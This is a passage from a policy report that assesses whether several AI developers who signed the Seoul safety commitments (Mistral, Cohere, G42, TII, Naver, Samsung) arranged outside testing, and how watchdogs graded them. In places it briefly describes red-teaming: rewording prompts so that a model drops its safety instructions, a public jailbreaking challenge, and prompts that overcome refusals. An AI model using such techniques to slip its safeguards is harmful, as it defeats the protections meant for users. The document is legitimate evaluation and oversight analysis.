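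The rating also applies to the model combined with a filter that screened its answers. Anyone who runs the model without the filter has a different system, possibly a much less cautious one. This is the weakness in Mistral's argument about customers' controls, because the good rating depends on somebody choosing to install them.

The verdict for Mistral is "tested by outsiders without the company's arrangement", based mainly on the MLCommons benchmark. The tests cover models older than Large 3, and neither gives much evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with a Mistral model.

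On the weak reading, Mistral has failed to keep the pledge. It has not explained how outsiders help to assess its models, and it has not published a framework for them to review. Mistral could have partly met this reading by saying that no outsider tests its models, as Z.ai did when it answered "no". Mistral's comments to AFP dealt with the index's method and the AI Act, and AFP reported no statement about testing.

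No public evidence shows that Mistral met the middle reading or the strong one. Its models may have been tested privately, or it may have had undisclosed contact with the AI Office or a French body. But a company that relied on such contact could easily have cited it in response to the Future of Life Institute's questions.

Mistral's best excuse is the definition of a frontier model. Its launch announcement ranked Large 3 among frontier "open-source models", a narrower claim than matching the best models of any kind. Mistral could reasonably argue that Large 3 trailed the closed American models, so the pledges did not require red-teaming it. It has not made that argument publicly, and the argument would not explain the missing framework. Documented outside testing of Large 4 before its release would change the verdict on both the middle and the strong readings.

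### What Cohere promises

Cohere announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, just in time for the deadline. The framework reflects the company's market, which is mainly businesses and public bodies, many of which run its models on their own servers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Cohere's the lowest score of the twelve frameworks it assessed, but the framework is more informative about the role of outsiders than the score might suggest.

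The firmest promise in Cohere (2025) is that before each significant model release, an independent third party will carry out a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's software. One passage refers to the security of "containers and models", but another refers only to the containers, which are the software packages in which customers run the models.

This is outside testing before release, but it covers different risks from the testing pledge made in Seoul. A penetration test can show whether an intruder could steal or tamper with a model, but not whether an ordinary user could get the model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Penetration tests belong under a separate item in the Seoul list of best practices, the protection of unreleased model weights.

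Cohere is less definite about red-teaming. It conducts exercises during development and after launch, and these "may include independent external parties" such as NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. This wording allows Cohere to use only its own staff, a weaker commitment than the one it made to the White House in September 2023.

The framework gives one example of what a red-teaming exercise produced. Red-teamers looked for cases in which a model stopped following its safety instructions when someone changed the wording, and Cohere turned the results into a standard test that it ran on later versions. This is sensible, but the company does not say whether outsiders took part, and the example concerns reliability more than severe risks.

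Cohere also mentions cooperation with "international AI Safety Institutes" and outside researchers, for example by submitting its public models to benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. It does not name the Canadian or British institute, or any particular exercise. Such an exercise could be an arranged evaluation, since submitting a model counts as agreeing to a test, but it could not meet the strong reading because the models are already public.

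### Cohere's case for setting severe risks aside

Cohere, unlike Mistral, has explained why it leaves catastrophic risks out of its tests. It argues that studies of these risks are immature and often don't explain clearly how harm would occur. In its view, research on biological weapons covers access to information but not the remaining steps to an attack, and does not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore tests for risks that it considers known, measurable or observable today.

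In early 2025 the criticism was partly reasonable. Learning facts from a chatbot is very different from making a weapon, and a fair study has to measure how much more the model helps than a search engine does. But uncertainty about a severe risk is also a reason to test for it. The Seoul signatories promised red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and there is by definition little research on novel threats. Cohere was free to publish a better method or ask specialists for one.

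The argument is also weaker for hacking than for biology. In its table of harms, Cohere rates the severity of malware as high to very high, but the likelihood as low in business settings because employers control how their staff use the tools. That is a fair assumption about a bank's employees, but the bank has less control over someone who has broken into its systems or obtained a Cohere model in some other way.

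Private deployment makes testing before release more important. When customers run a model on their own servers, Cohere cannot see their data or monitor what people ask. It can cut off abusive accounts on its own service but relies on private customers to do their own monitoring. A dangerous ability that Cohere missed before release could go unnoticed in a private deployment for a long time.

Cohere considers a model acceptable to launch if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions, a rule it calls its "bright line". The rule can detect a new model that produces more hateful text or follows its guardrails less well. It is badly suited to dangerous abilities, because a model that becomes much better at writing attack code has not regressed on anything Cohere measures. An outside evaluator would more likely ask what new abilities the model has.

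### Cohere's outside testers and the verdict

The clearest sign that outsiders have red-teamed Cohere's models comes from a supplier, the AI security company Alice. Alice says on its website that its experts red-team Cohere's features and model releases by imitating malicious users. A customer quoted there calls Alice's data especially important for evaluating threat actors, the people or groups behind deliberate attacks.

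The account is plausible but is also marketing material. It omits the models, dates and findings, and it is unclear whether the exercises covered weapons or serious hacking, or only more familiar kinds of abuse. Alice's independence is also limited, because it supplies risky prompts and annotations that Cohere uses to train its models. It therefore helps build the safeguards that its own experts then test.

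The verdict for Cohere is "no evidence found", because no public source shows an outside test of a Cohere model for a severe risk. This ranks below Mistral's verdict, though Cohere clearly does more with outsiders. Mistral's verdict reflects tests that outsiders ran on their own initiative, and it earns the company no credit. If Cohere or Alice showed that their exercises tested a named model for serious hacking, and reported the main findings, Cohere would move up to "arranged and evidenced".

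On the weak reading, Cohere has largely kept the pledge. It describes how outsiders may help test its models, and it thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. It does not say whether any outsider checks that the company follows the framework. Its chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a model is ready for customers. Cohere aligns its security programme with SOC 2, a standard for auditing a company's security controls, but such an audit would cover only part of the framework.

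On the middle reading, Cohere has not shown that it kept the pledge. The red-teaming it describes may involve outsiders, and Alice's account suggests that some of it does, but neither Cohere nor Alice connects the work to severe threats. Cohere is even further from showing that it kept the pledge on the strong reading, because the only outside test it firmly promises before release is the penetration test.

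Cohere can't easily use the definition of frontier AI to exempt itself, given the title of its framework and its broader pledge to the White House. The EU Code would require Cohere to use outside evaluators only if it offered a model with systemic risk in Europe. Unless it does, nobody can compel it to test for the dangers it calls speculative.

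## G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung

Cohere's only firm promise of outside testing before release was a penetration test of its software. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, promised that outsiders would check every year whether it was following its own safety framework. Z.ai, Mistral and Cohere have made no similar promise. Naver has published two versions of a framework, and the second drops the tier for frontier models. Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) had published none by December 2025.

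### Reviewing a framework and testing a model

Outsiders can help with a safety framework without using the company's models, by advising the company while it drafts the rules or by reviewing the framework afterwards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adequacy reviews, which assess whether the rules and the way the company applies them are good enough to contain the risk, from compliance reviews, which assess whether the company follows the rules.

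Neither is an external evaluation, because the reviewer can work from documents and interviews without running the model. Suppose a framework requires only a public multiple-choice test on biology before each release. A reviewer could confirm that staff had run the test every time, and the company would pass the review, although nobody had checked whether the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. An outside tester might find that out in a week, but would not learn whether the company follows its other rules.

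A compliance review can still provide evidence about testing if it goes deep enough. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm works from sources such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company only acknowledges that the review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and domain experts also study internal reports, interview staff and examine technical systems, and the company publishes a summary. Only a review close to the comprehensive version would show whether a company's own tests for dangerous abilities were serious.

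Part of the paper's case for reviews is that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers. The main objection is that reviewers see sensitive material, which creates a security risk. In the paper's example, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Reviews may also cost too much for smaller developers, but that is a poor excuse for G42, a holding group with businesses ranging from molecular biology to space exploration.

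### What G42 promised

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. The table groups promises and practices that involve or may involve outsiders according to what the outsiders do.

| Promise or practice | Outsiders | Kind of involvement | Tests a G42 model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with drafting the framework | METR and SaferAI | Advice | No |
| Annual external review | Not named | Review of the framework, of G42's conduct, or both | No |
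| Annual transparency report | The public | Disclosure | No |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Industry partners | Exchange of information | No |
| Engagement on safety standards | Government agencies, universities and regulators | Advice on standards | No |
| Red-teaming | Not stated whether outsiders take part | Possibly testing | Possibly |

The annual review is the most valuable of these promises, and G42 has described it in two ways. The framework, as METR quotes it, calls for a yearly external review of the document "to ensure adequacy", in which G42's practices are compared with industry standards. In its announcement, G42 (2025) wrote of annual external reviews "to ensure compliance". Homewood and colleagues took the promise to cover compliance, and named G42 and Anthropic as the two companies that had committed to commission compliance reviews. Anthropic's wording was clearer, because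 it promised a third-party review of whether the company had followed its policy's main procedures.

The framework is the governing document, so a review of adequacy alone would probably satisfy it. But G42 advertised a compliance review and cannot fairly deliver something weaker. One reviewer could assess both adequacy and compliance. Homewood and colleagues may also have known what G42 meant, because METR and SaferAI were among the organisations behind their paper and had both advised G42 on the framework. SaferAI is a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

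G42's promise on red-teaming is vaguer. Its framework has four levels of safeguards for releasing a model, with red-teaming and adversarial testing at the third. According to the passages METR quotes, G42 will define a threshold that calls for such safeguards only after a model reaches the current threshold. The timetable separately schedules red-teaming exercises for the second half of the first year, so some may have taken place anyway. The summary does not require G42 to use outside testers.

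### How G42 decides whether a model is dangerous

G42 monitors two dangerous abilities, help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. The first includes, for example, detailed advice that would enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. The announcement also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but the summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible later addition.

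G42 first tests its models on public and in-house benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have judged "definitively below" the danger threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 moves on to in-depth evaluations, which include retraining the model, giving it tools and finding prompts that overcome its refusals. G42 may also test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language.

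This presumption resembles the frontier exemption but uses a better comparison, because the level of danger it refers to does not change when a rival releases a better model. A G42 model could be far behind the leading models and still need a full test. The rule also gives outside testing a small role in the framework, although the tests are of other companies' models.

The rule has weaknesses. A model can score badly because of poor prompting or weak English, and an Arabic model that fails an English biology quiz might do much better in Arabic. The passage also does not specify who decides that the reference model is definitively safe. Suitable reference models may also become scarce. OpenAI already placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for hacking, so G42 would need an older or weaker model for comparison.

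### What G42 has shown since

On a yearly schedule, G42's first external review and transparency report were due by February 2026. Its web page on the framework lists annual transparency reports among its practices but offers only the framework for download. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the promised review and records no result, though the review was not yet overdue.

There is also no public record of a reviewer's name or findings. G42 could have had a review done privately, since it did not promise to publish the outcome. But even the minimal version of a review in Homewood and colleagues' scheme includes a public acknowledgement, and a secret review would add little to the accountability that G42 advertised.

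G42 launched one visible product alongside the framework, the X-Risks Leaderboard, which rates AI models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard is built on a test suite at Inception, G42's AI company, so for G42's own models this is internal testing. Inception's chief executive, Andrew Jackson, is also G42's Chief Responsible AI Officer and leads the board that oversees the framework. The board's other three members also hold posts at G42. If the leaderboard rates another developer's model, an outsider has tested that model without the developer arranging it.

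*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks, shows the same split between reviewing and testing. It gave G42 the highest mark for involving external auditors and zero for having third parties replicate its evaluations. SaferAI had previously worked for G42, which is a reason for caution about the high mark but makes the zero more credible.

No public source shows an outside test of a G42 model for a severe risk, so the verdict for G42 is "no evidence found". On the weak reading of the pledge, G42 has done better than most, because it named its advisers and described a yearly review. It did not say whether outsiders test its models.

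Whether G42 broke the pledge on the middle reading depends on whether it has had a frontier model since May 2024, and it probably has not. METR quotes G42's testing rule under a remark about companies that "have not yet trained and deployed frontier models", and G42's best-known models, the Jais family, are built for Arabic and have not led the field in general ability. Not having a frontier model would excuse the missing red-teaming, but G42 has not made that argument itself, and it put the word "frontier" in the names of both its framework and its governance board. The exemption also would not cover the annual review, which G42 promised regardless of any model's ability.

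### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the other Emirati signatory, is the applied research arm of a government council in Abu Dhabi and develops the Falcon language models. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed it among six signatories that had not published a framework. Without one, outsiders have nothing to review and no compliance to check. TII also has not publicly explained what part outsiders play in assessing its models, so it has not met even the weak reading of the pledge.

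Of the four, TII has the clearest record of competing near the frontier, but mostly from before it signed the pledge in Seoul. Falcon 180B, released with open weights in September 2023, eight months before the summit, led a widely used ranking of open pre-trained models, and TII placed it just behind GPT-4 among all models. TII's main releases after the summit were much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, had 34 billion. TII promoted such models mainly for what they could do on modest hardware.

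If that remained true, TII had no frontier model to red-team after it signed. It could defend the exemption more easily than Mistral could for Large 3. But TII would have to claim the exemption openly and still produce the framework.

The verdict for TII is again "no evidence found", and the support is as weak as it was for MiniMax, because TII may have described a test only in a technical paper. Anyone can download Falcon, and a university may well have tested a version for weapons or hacking capabilities, but that would not count towards TII's own record.

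### Who could test a model in the Emirates

Neither G42 nor the Technology Innovation Institute has an obvious state tester in the United Arab Emirates. The country is not in the international evaluation network, but its government could still name a body to do the testing, as the Seoul text allows, or ask another country's institute to help.

A domestic tester would also have trouble proving its independence. TII belongs to the government, and G42's long-standing chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. If another Abu Dhabi agency tested Falcon, the test would be close to an internal audit. CAICT, by contrast, has no reported stake in Z.ai.

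A private foreign evaluator would therefore be more convincing for both companies, and probably easier to find. G42, at least, already knew one candidate, METR, which had helped it write its framework.

### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver moved fastest of the seven, publishing its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul announcement. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

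NAVER (2024) covered two risks, each with its own method. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems cause "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example. Both are among the severe risks that the Seoul signatories had in mind, so the framework's choice of risks was closer to the pledge than Cohere's.

For loss of control, Naver's quarterly evaluations applied only to frontier AI. Naver proposed using computing power to judge when performance had grown enough to require an earlier test. It would set a schedule for "future AI" once that level's abilities became clearer, and it had no schedule for "hyper-scale AI", the lowest level.

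Naver's flagship language model, HyperCLOVA X, may have belonged to that lowest level. Naver's cloud business calls it a "hyperscale AI language model" in *HyperCLOVA X*, an account of its development published on Futurium, a European Commission platform. "Hyperscale" is only weak evidence, because Koreans commonly use the word for any large language model, and the framework also recommended periodic reviews for language models in general. Naver never publicly assigned HyperCLOVA X to a level, so outsiders could not tell whether the three-month cycle applied to any model.

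For misuse, Naver used a matrix that sorted systems by whether they serve a general or a special purpose and by how much they need safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

The bottom right cell of the matrix does commit Naver not to deploy, as called for in the Seoul text. But staff decide how great the need for guardrails is, and the framework sets no test result on which to base that decision. In its comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's, and listed it as the only one with no measures to protect model weights from theft. An outside tester could have supplied evidence on capabilities, but Naver gave outsiders no part in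 applying the matrix.

### Naver's outside partners

The framework lists Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) as technology partners, and Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative as a policy partner. Naver credits its partnerships with academia and industry for research on Korean-language safety data. It applies three such datasets, SQuARe, KoSBI and KoBBQ, to HyperCLOVA X. They cover sensitive questions and social bias, including prejudices specific to Korea that English benchmarks often miss. They do not test whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

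The closest thing to external red-teaming was Naver's first Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, held in April 2024. Participants tried to make language models fail in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaking. Naver listed the event under external collaboration and described the results as unethical answers that were biased or discriminatory.

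The event does not count towards the verdict, because it took place a month before Naver signed in Seoul. Repeating it a year later would have earned Naver little credit, because cyberattacks are the only one of the seven areas close to a severe risk, and the framework does not identify the models tested or give findings on that area. Members of the public also probably lack the skill to test whether a model can exploit a serious software flaw. Still, the challenge shows that Naver was willing to let strangers attack language models and to tell the public about it, which Mistral has not shown.

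### The second version

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, renamed the first version "Beta" and shifted the focus from AI models to the services built on them. Lee (2026) reported the launch at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, and presented the change as an expansion.

Naver gives three good reasons for testing services. AI now runs inside products such as its shopping agent, so the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Many services combine several models, including some from other companies, and the combination can create risks that no single model has. South Korea also has a new AI law.

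The second version of Naver's framework drops the category for loss of control, the tier for frontier AI and the three-month evaluation cycle, and Naver does not explain the removals. The second version also does not report whether any of the evaluations due under the first took place, although eight quarters had passed. The new classification combines three groups to protect (users, society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). A weapon made with a model's help would fall under the physical safety of society, but Naver does not mention weapons.

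The new matrix also lacks the cell that forbade release. Its most demanding response is an impact assessment before launch, followed by continued safety evaluations. Naver also checks whether each service meets its safety standards. That check could presumably stop a launch, but the rule is less explicit than before.

Services may not be as new to the framework as the announcement implied. The Korean text of the 2024 version defines AI systems as including both models and services, a phrase missing from the corresponding English passage. However, Naver could have added the definition later. The available Korean copy names the AI Safety Center as its manager, and Naver founded the center only in March 2026, so it must have edited the text after first publication.

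Naver did not break the Seoul pledge simply by changing its framework, because the text allows explained revisions. But the revised framework has no thresholds for severe risk and no rule on when not to deploy, so it no longer contains much of what commitments I to IV were meant to produce.

The second version is slightly more specific about outside involvement. Naver seeks advice from independent experts "in AI Safety evaluations and key decision-making processes". It also collaborates with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, and describes the purpose as taking part in international discussions and sharing its experience. Naver does not report that either body has tested HyperCLOVA X or any other model, and the experts' advice is not a test either.

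### What South Korea offers

South Korean signatories that wanted a government test could ask their national AI Safety Institute, an option the Emirati signatories lack. The South Korean government opened the institute in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. It could also test a model in Korean, which foreign testers usually cannot do well.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds legal duties but does not require outside testing. Most of its stricter rules concern "high-impact" AI, a category based on use in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. Naver built its new matrix around this category, treating services in those fields as a "special domain" with stricter requirements. The category covers a tool that screens job applicants but not a general chatbot that could help with a pathogen, because the chatbot is not deployed in a regulated field.

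Developers of very large models have a separate duty to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. The duty applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the implementing decree and ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers must then report the results to the science ministry, though, as with a Chinese filing, the results can come from the company's own staff.

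The Act could still encourage external testing, because developers that must report their risk assessments have a reason to ask the institute for a test, and the ministry has a reason to want independent figures. But the Act's threshold is so high that it probably excludes most Korean models for now, so Naver and Samsung could comply without showing the institute a model.

### Was HyperCLOVA X a frontier model?

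Naver's best claim to frontier status is its early start. Its cloud business says Naver was the third company in the world to reveal a large language model, when it presented the first HyperCLOVA in 2021. But the Seoul text defines frontier AI by ability, and an early release does not show that Naver's models match the best of 2024 or later.

More recently, however, the team led by Naver Cloud did not advance to the next round of a government-backed contest to develop a national foundation model. The three teams that advanced were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (MLex, *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*). This is imperfect evidence about ability, because the organisers also considered whether each team had developed its model independently, but it makes it hard to present Naver as a clear leader even in South Korea.

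HyperCLOVA X therefore probably was not a frontier model under the Seoul definition, and Naver could have used that to explain the absence of external red-teaming. That argument is awkward, however, because the second version of Naver's framework describes the first as a way to manage "the risks of frontier AI models". Since Naver has published rules for testing frontier models, it should at least state whether it had any.

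The verdict for Naver is "no evidence found". On the weak reading, it has partly kept the pledge by naming the universities, experts and public bodies it works with, but it has not said whether any of them tests its models or checks whether it follows the framework. On the middle reading, the missing tests may be excusable, but only Naver can confirm that. The verdict would rise to "arranged and evidenced" if an announcement named a version of HyperCLOVA X that the institute had tested for hacking or weapons risks and gave the main findings.

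### Samsung and on-device AI

Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre. METR does not count it among the twelve frameworks on severe risks, and mentions it alongside IBM's summary of existing governance practices. Elsewhere METR describes the Samsung and IBM texts as "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether a framework limited to devices can fulfil the pledge.

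One argument for accepting Samsung's framework is that the company sells phones. Memory and battery life limit the size of a model on a phone, so it will be much less capable than the largest models of the same period. Testing whether a small model that summarises messages could help design a virus would waste an expert's time. A framework that deals with privacy, harmful content and wrong answers on devices may do more for Samsung's customers than borrowed thresholds for catastrophic risk.

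But the Seoul text is about a model's capabilities, and "on-device" only describes where it runs. Samsung also develops models for use beyond phones. Of the three sizes in its Gauss2 family, announced in November 2024, only the smallest was designed specifically for devices with limited computing power. A framework for devices includes no threshold for the larger two, and no plan for what Samsung would do if one of them turned out to be dangerous.

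Outside testing can be more useful when a model runs entirely on a phone, because the company usually cannot see what people ask it, much as Cohere cannot see into its customers' private systems. Samsung has more control than the developer of an open-weight model because it can send out updates, but it has to know about a problem before an update can help.

Some of the most capable AI on Samsung's phones comes from Google, which has arranged outside tests of its Gemini models. Those tests count toward Google's testing pledge and give Samsung some reassurance about Google's models, but they provide no information about the models Samsung trains itself.

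Samsung has not presented Gauss as a match for the leading models, and there is little evidence that it was one. The frontier exemption would then excuse the missing red-teaming, but Samsung would still have to publish a framework on severe risks. A company below the frontier can do so by stating in advance when heavier testing would begin. Magic, which joined the pledges later, said it would introduce a full system of tests for dangerous abilities once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark. METR has also drafted an example of a safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which Samsung or TII could have adapted.

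The verdict for Samsung is "no evidence found". No public source describes an outsider testing a Samsung model for a severe risk, and Samsung has not publicly described any outside work that would satisfy the weak reading.

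## How trackers, indexes and governments judged compliance

The Seoul text does not appoint anyone to check whether the signatories keep their pledges. Four non-profits have done some of this checking, each measuring something different. METR keeps a list of the companies that have published a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories on how far they had followed through. SaferAI scored the content of the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade what companies do in practice. Only the institute asks whether outsiders tested a particular model before release. It covers only two of the seven signatories outside the United States, Mistral and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai).

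### Whether a framework exists

METR's test is the simplest and the hardest to dispute, because it checks only whether a company has published a policy on severe risks. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. Two of the eleven American signatories lacked a policy, compared with six of the nine others. Outside the United States, only Cohere, G42 and Naver had one that METR counted.

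METR warns that it does not endorse the substance of the documents it lists. Cohere's framework, which sets most catastrophic risks aside, has the same kind of entry as Anthropic's. The list also doesn't show whether a company follows its framework or whether outsiders have tested any of its models. It is useful because it shows which companies have published a framework, the only commitment for which the Seoul text set a firm deadline.

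The Midas Project went further and graded the companies, announcing its results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one component of the pledge. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, hacking, model autonomy and deception.

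The Midas Project's *Seoul Tracker* covers what the group's website calls "five key components" of the promise to adopt risk policies with red lines. The announcement of the results does not mention testing by outsiders, so a company could presumably have earned a good grade in February 2025 without showing a model to anyone outside the company.

The announcement names few companies, but a few more results can be inferred by combining its figures with METR's list. Six of the original sixteen companies had no framework on severe risks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Zhipu. There were also six F grades, which probably went to these companies because they had no framework to grade. If all six fell short, they, Meta and xAI account for eight of the ten failures. The other two failures must then be among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, G42 and Naver, and the other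 six of these companies met every component. Only five of the eight are American, so at least one of Cohere, G42 and Naver satisfied a fairly strict grader on every component.

### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI's paper, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is the most detailed of the four assessments. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

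Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Best practice among the twelve | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
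| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The widest gap is in governance, which includes audits, board oversight and transparency. Companies could close much of that gap by adopting commitments that others in the industry have already made. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. On the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, while the median was zero and Anthropic scored 75%.

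These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul pledge. SaferAI compared the companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and it accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. The Seoul text does not ask for a chief risk officer or for a risk tolerance expressed as the probability and severity of harm, so a company could keep every Seoul promise and still score poorly. The criteria also check whether a company's text contains a commitment, not how good that commitment is. The researchers acknowledge that a written commitment may differ from what a company does.

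SaferAI could score only companies that had published a framework, so its ranking omits Mistral, Zhipu and TII, which missed the deadline. Cohere is therefore last, and a reader who saw only the ranking might take it for the least compliant signatory.

### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence until 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

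| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Grade for risk assessment | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | F (0.65) |
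| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Outside testing falls under the risk assessment domain, where three of the six indicators concern outsiders: whether independent experts tested the model before release, whether anyone reviewed the company's own evaluations, and whether the company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its models' behaviour. The grading guide reserves an A for companies with independent review, describes a D as fragmented assessment with "no external review", and defines an F as no credible assessment. The Fs for Z.ai and Mistral therefore reflect gaps in their own published tests as well as the lack of outside testers.

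The index also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, one of ten in a different domain, information sharing. It records whether a company signed and whether its framework is public, but does not cover testing by outsiders. The institute relies on Anthropic's own survey response when it describes the company's framework as substantially implemented.

Breaking the pledge seems to have almost no effect on a company's score in the index. Neither Zhipu, which promised a framework in Seoul, nor Alibaba Cloud, which made no such promise, has published one. The reviewers gave the two companies the same grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and their overall scores differ by one hundredth of a point. That is reasonable in an index of safety practice, because the danger from an untested model does not depend on what its developer signed, but it makes the overall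 grade a poor measure of whether a company kept its word.

Even a great improvement in testing would change the overall grade only slightly, because risk assessment is one of six equally weighted parts. If Mistral had raised its risk assessment grade from an F to a C+, the best any company received there, and its other grades had stayed the same, its total would have risen by at most 0.38, to about 0.71. That is roughly the bottom of a D-, still behind Z.ai and Alibaba. Readers interested in outside testing need to look at the evidence under that indicator rather than the overall grade.

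The results of Z.ai (Zhipu) over time need the same caution. The company failed in the summer of 2025, then received a D that winter and a D- in 2026. Asked about outside testing in the same three rounds, it first stated an intention, then named a tester, then answered no. The change in grades may not reflect these answers, because the overall grade also covers privacy, whistleblowing and several other subjects, and the institute added two indicators in 2026.

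### Four companies on every scorecard

G42, Naver, Zhipu and Mistral show how much a compliance verdict depends on the question asked. The last row of the table repeats the verdicts on outside testing for severe risks from the earlier sections on each company.

| Question | G42 | Naver | Zhipu | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it published a framework? (METR, December 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
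| Did it fulfil every component by February 2025? (The Midas Project) | Possibly | Possibly | Almost certainly not | No |
| How much does its framework promise? (SaferAI) | Between 8% and 34% | Between 8% and 34% | No score | No score |
| How safe are its practices? (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Not graded | Not graded | D- | F |
| Did outsiders test a model for severe risks? | No evidence found | No evidence found | Arranged, on the company's word only | Tested, but without its arrangement |

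On METR's question of whether a company has published a framework, G42 and Naver pass and Zhipu and Mistral fail. The order nearly reverses on outside testing, because Zhipu at least named a tester for one model and outsiders have tested Mistral's models. This is little to the credit of Zhipu or Mistral, but it shows that a published framework is weak evidence that a company has brought in testers.

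Naver's case also shows how quickly a scorecard can go out of date. METR and SaferAI assessed its first framework, which had a tier for frontier AI and a rule against releasing certain systems. Naver dropped both in its July 2026 version and did not explain why. It would still pass a check that records only whether a document exists. The SaferAI researchers found that other companies had weakened their commitments between versions. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

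G42's framework earned the top mark on auditors, but the grading covered only the text, so it would not detect any shortfall in practice since then. A grader assessing practice would have asked for the result of the first annual review. The Future of Life Institute could have done this, but it has not graded G42.

The index chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. For the 2026 edition, it considered rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and whether a company was still investing in frontier systems. The aim was also to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Cohere, G42, Naver, Samsung and TII were not among the nine chosen. Their absence gives some support to the argument that they had no frontier model to test, though a list limited to nine companies does not show whether their models met the Seoul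 definition.

Alibaba and DeepSeek already represented Asia, so the institute did not need Zhipu (Z.ai) to fill a regional place and apparently thought its models capable enough to include. Mistral was the only European company and may have been included partly because of the regional rule.

### Company statements, weights and silence

The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. This assumption is riskiest for survey answers. Outsiders could easily check whether Z.ai had published a framework, as it apparently claimed in late 2025, but they cannot check how many days a tester had access to an unreleased model unless the tester confirms it.

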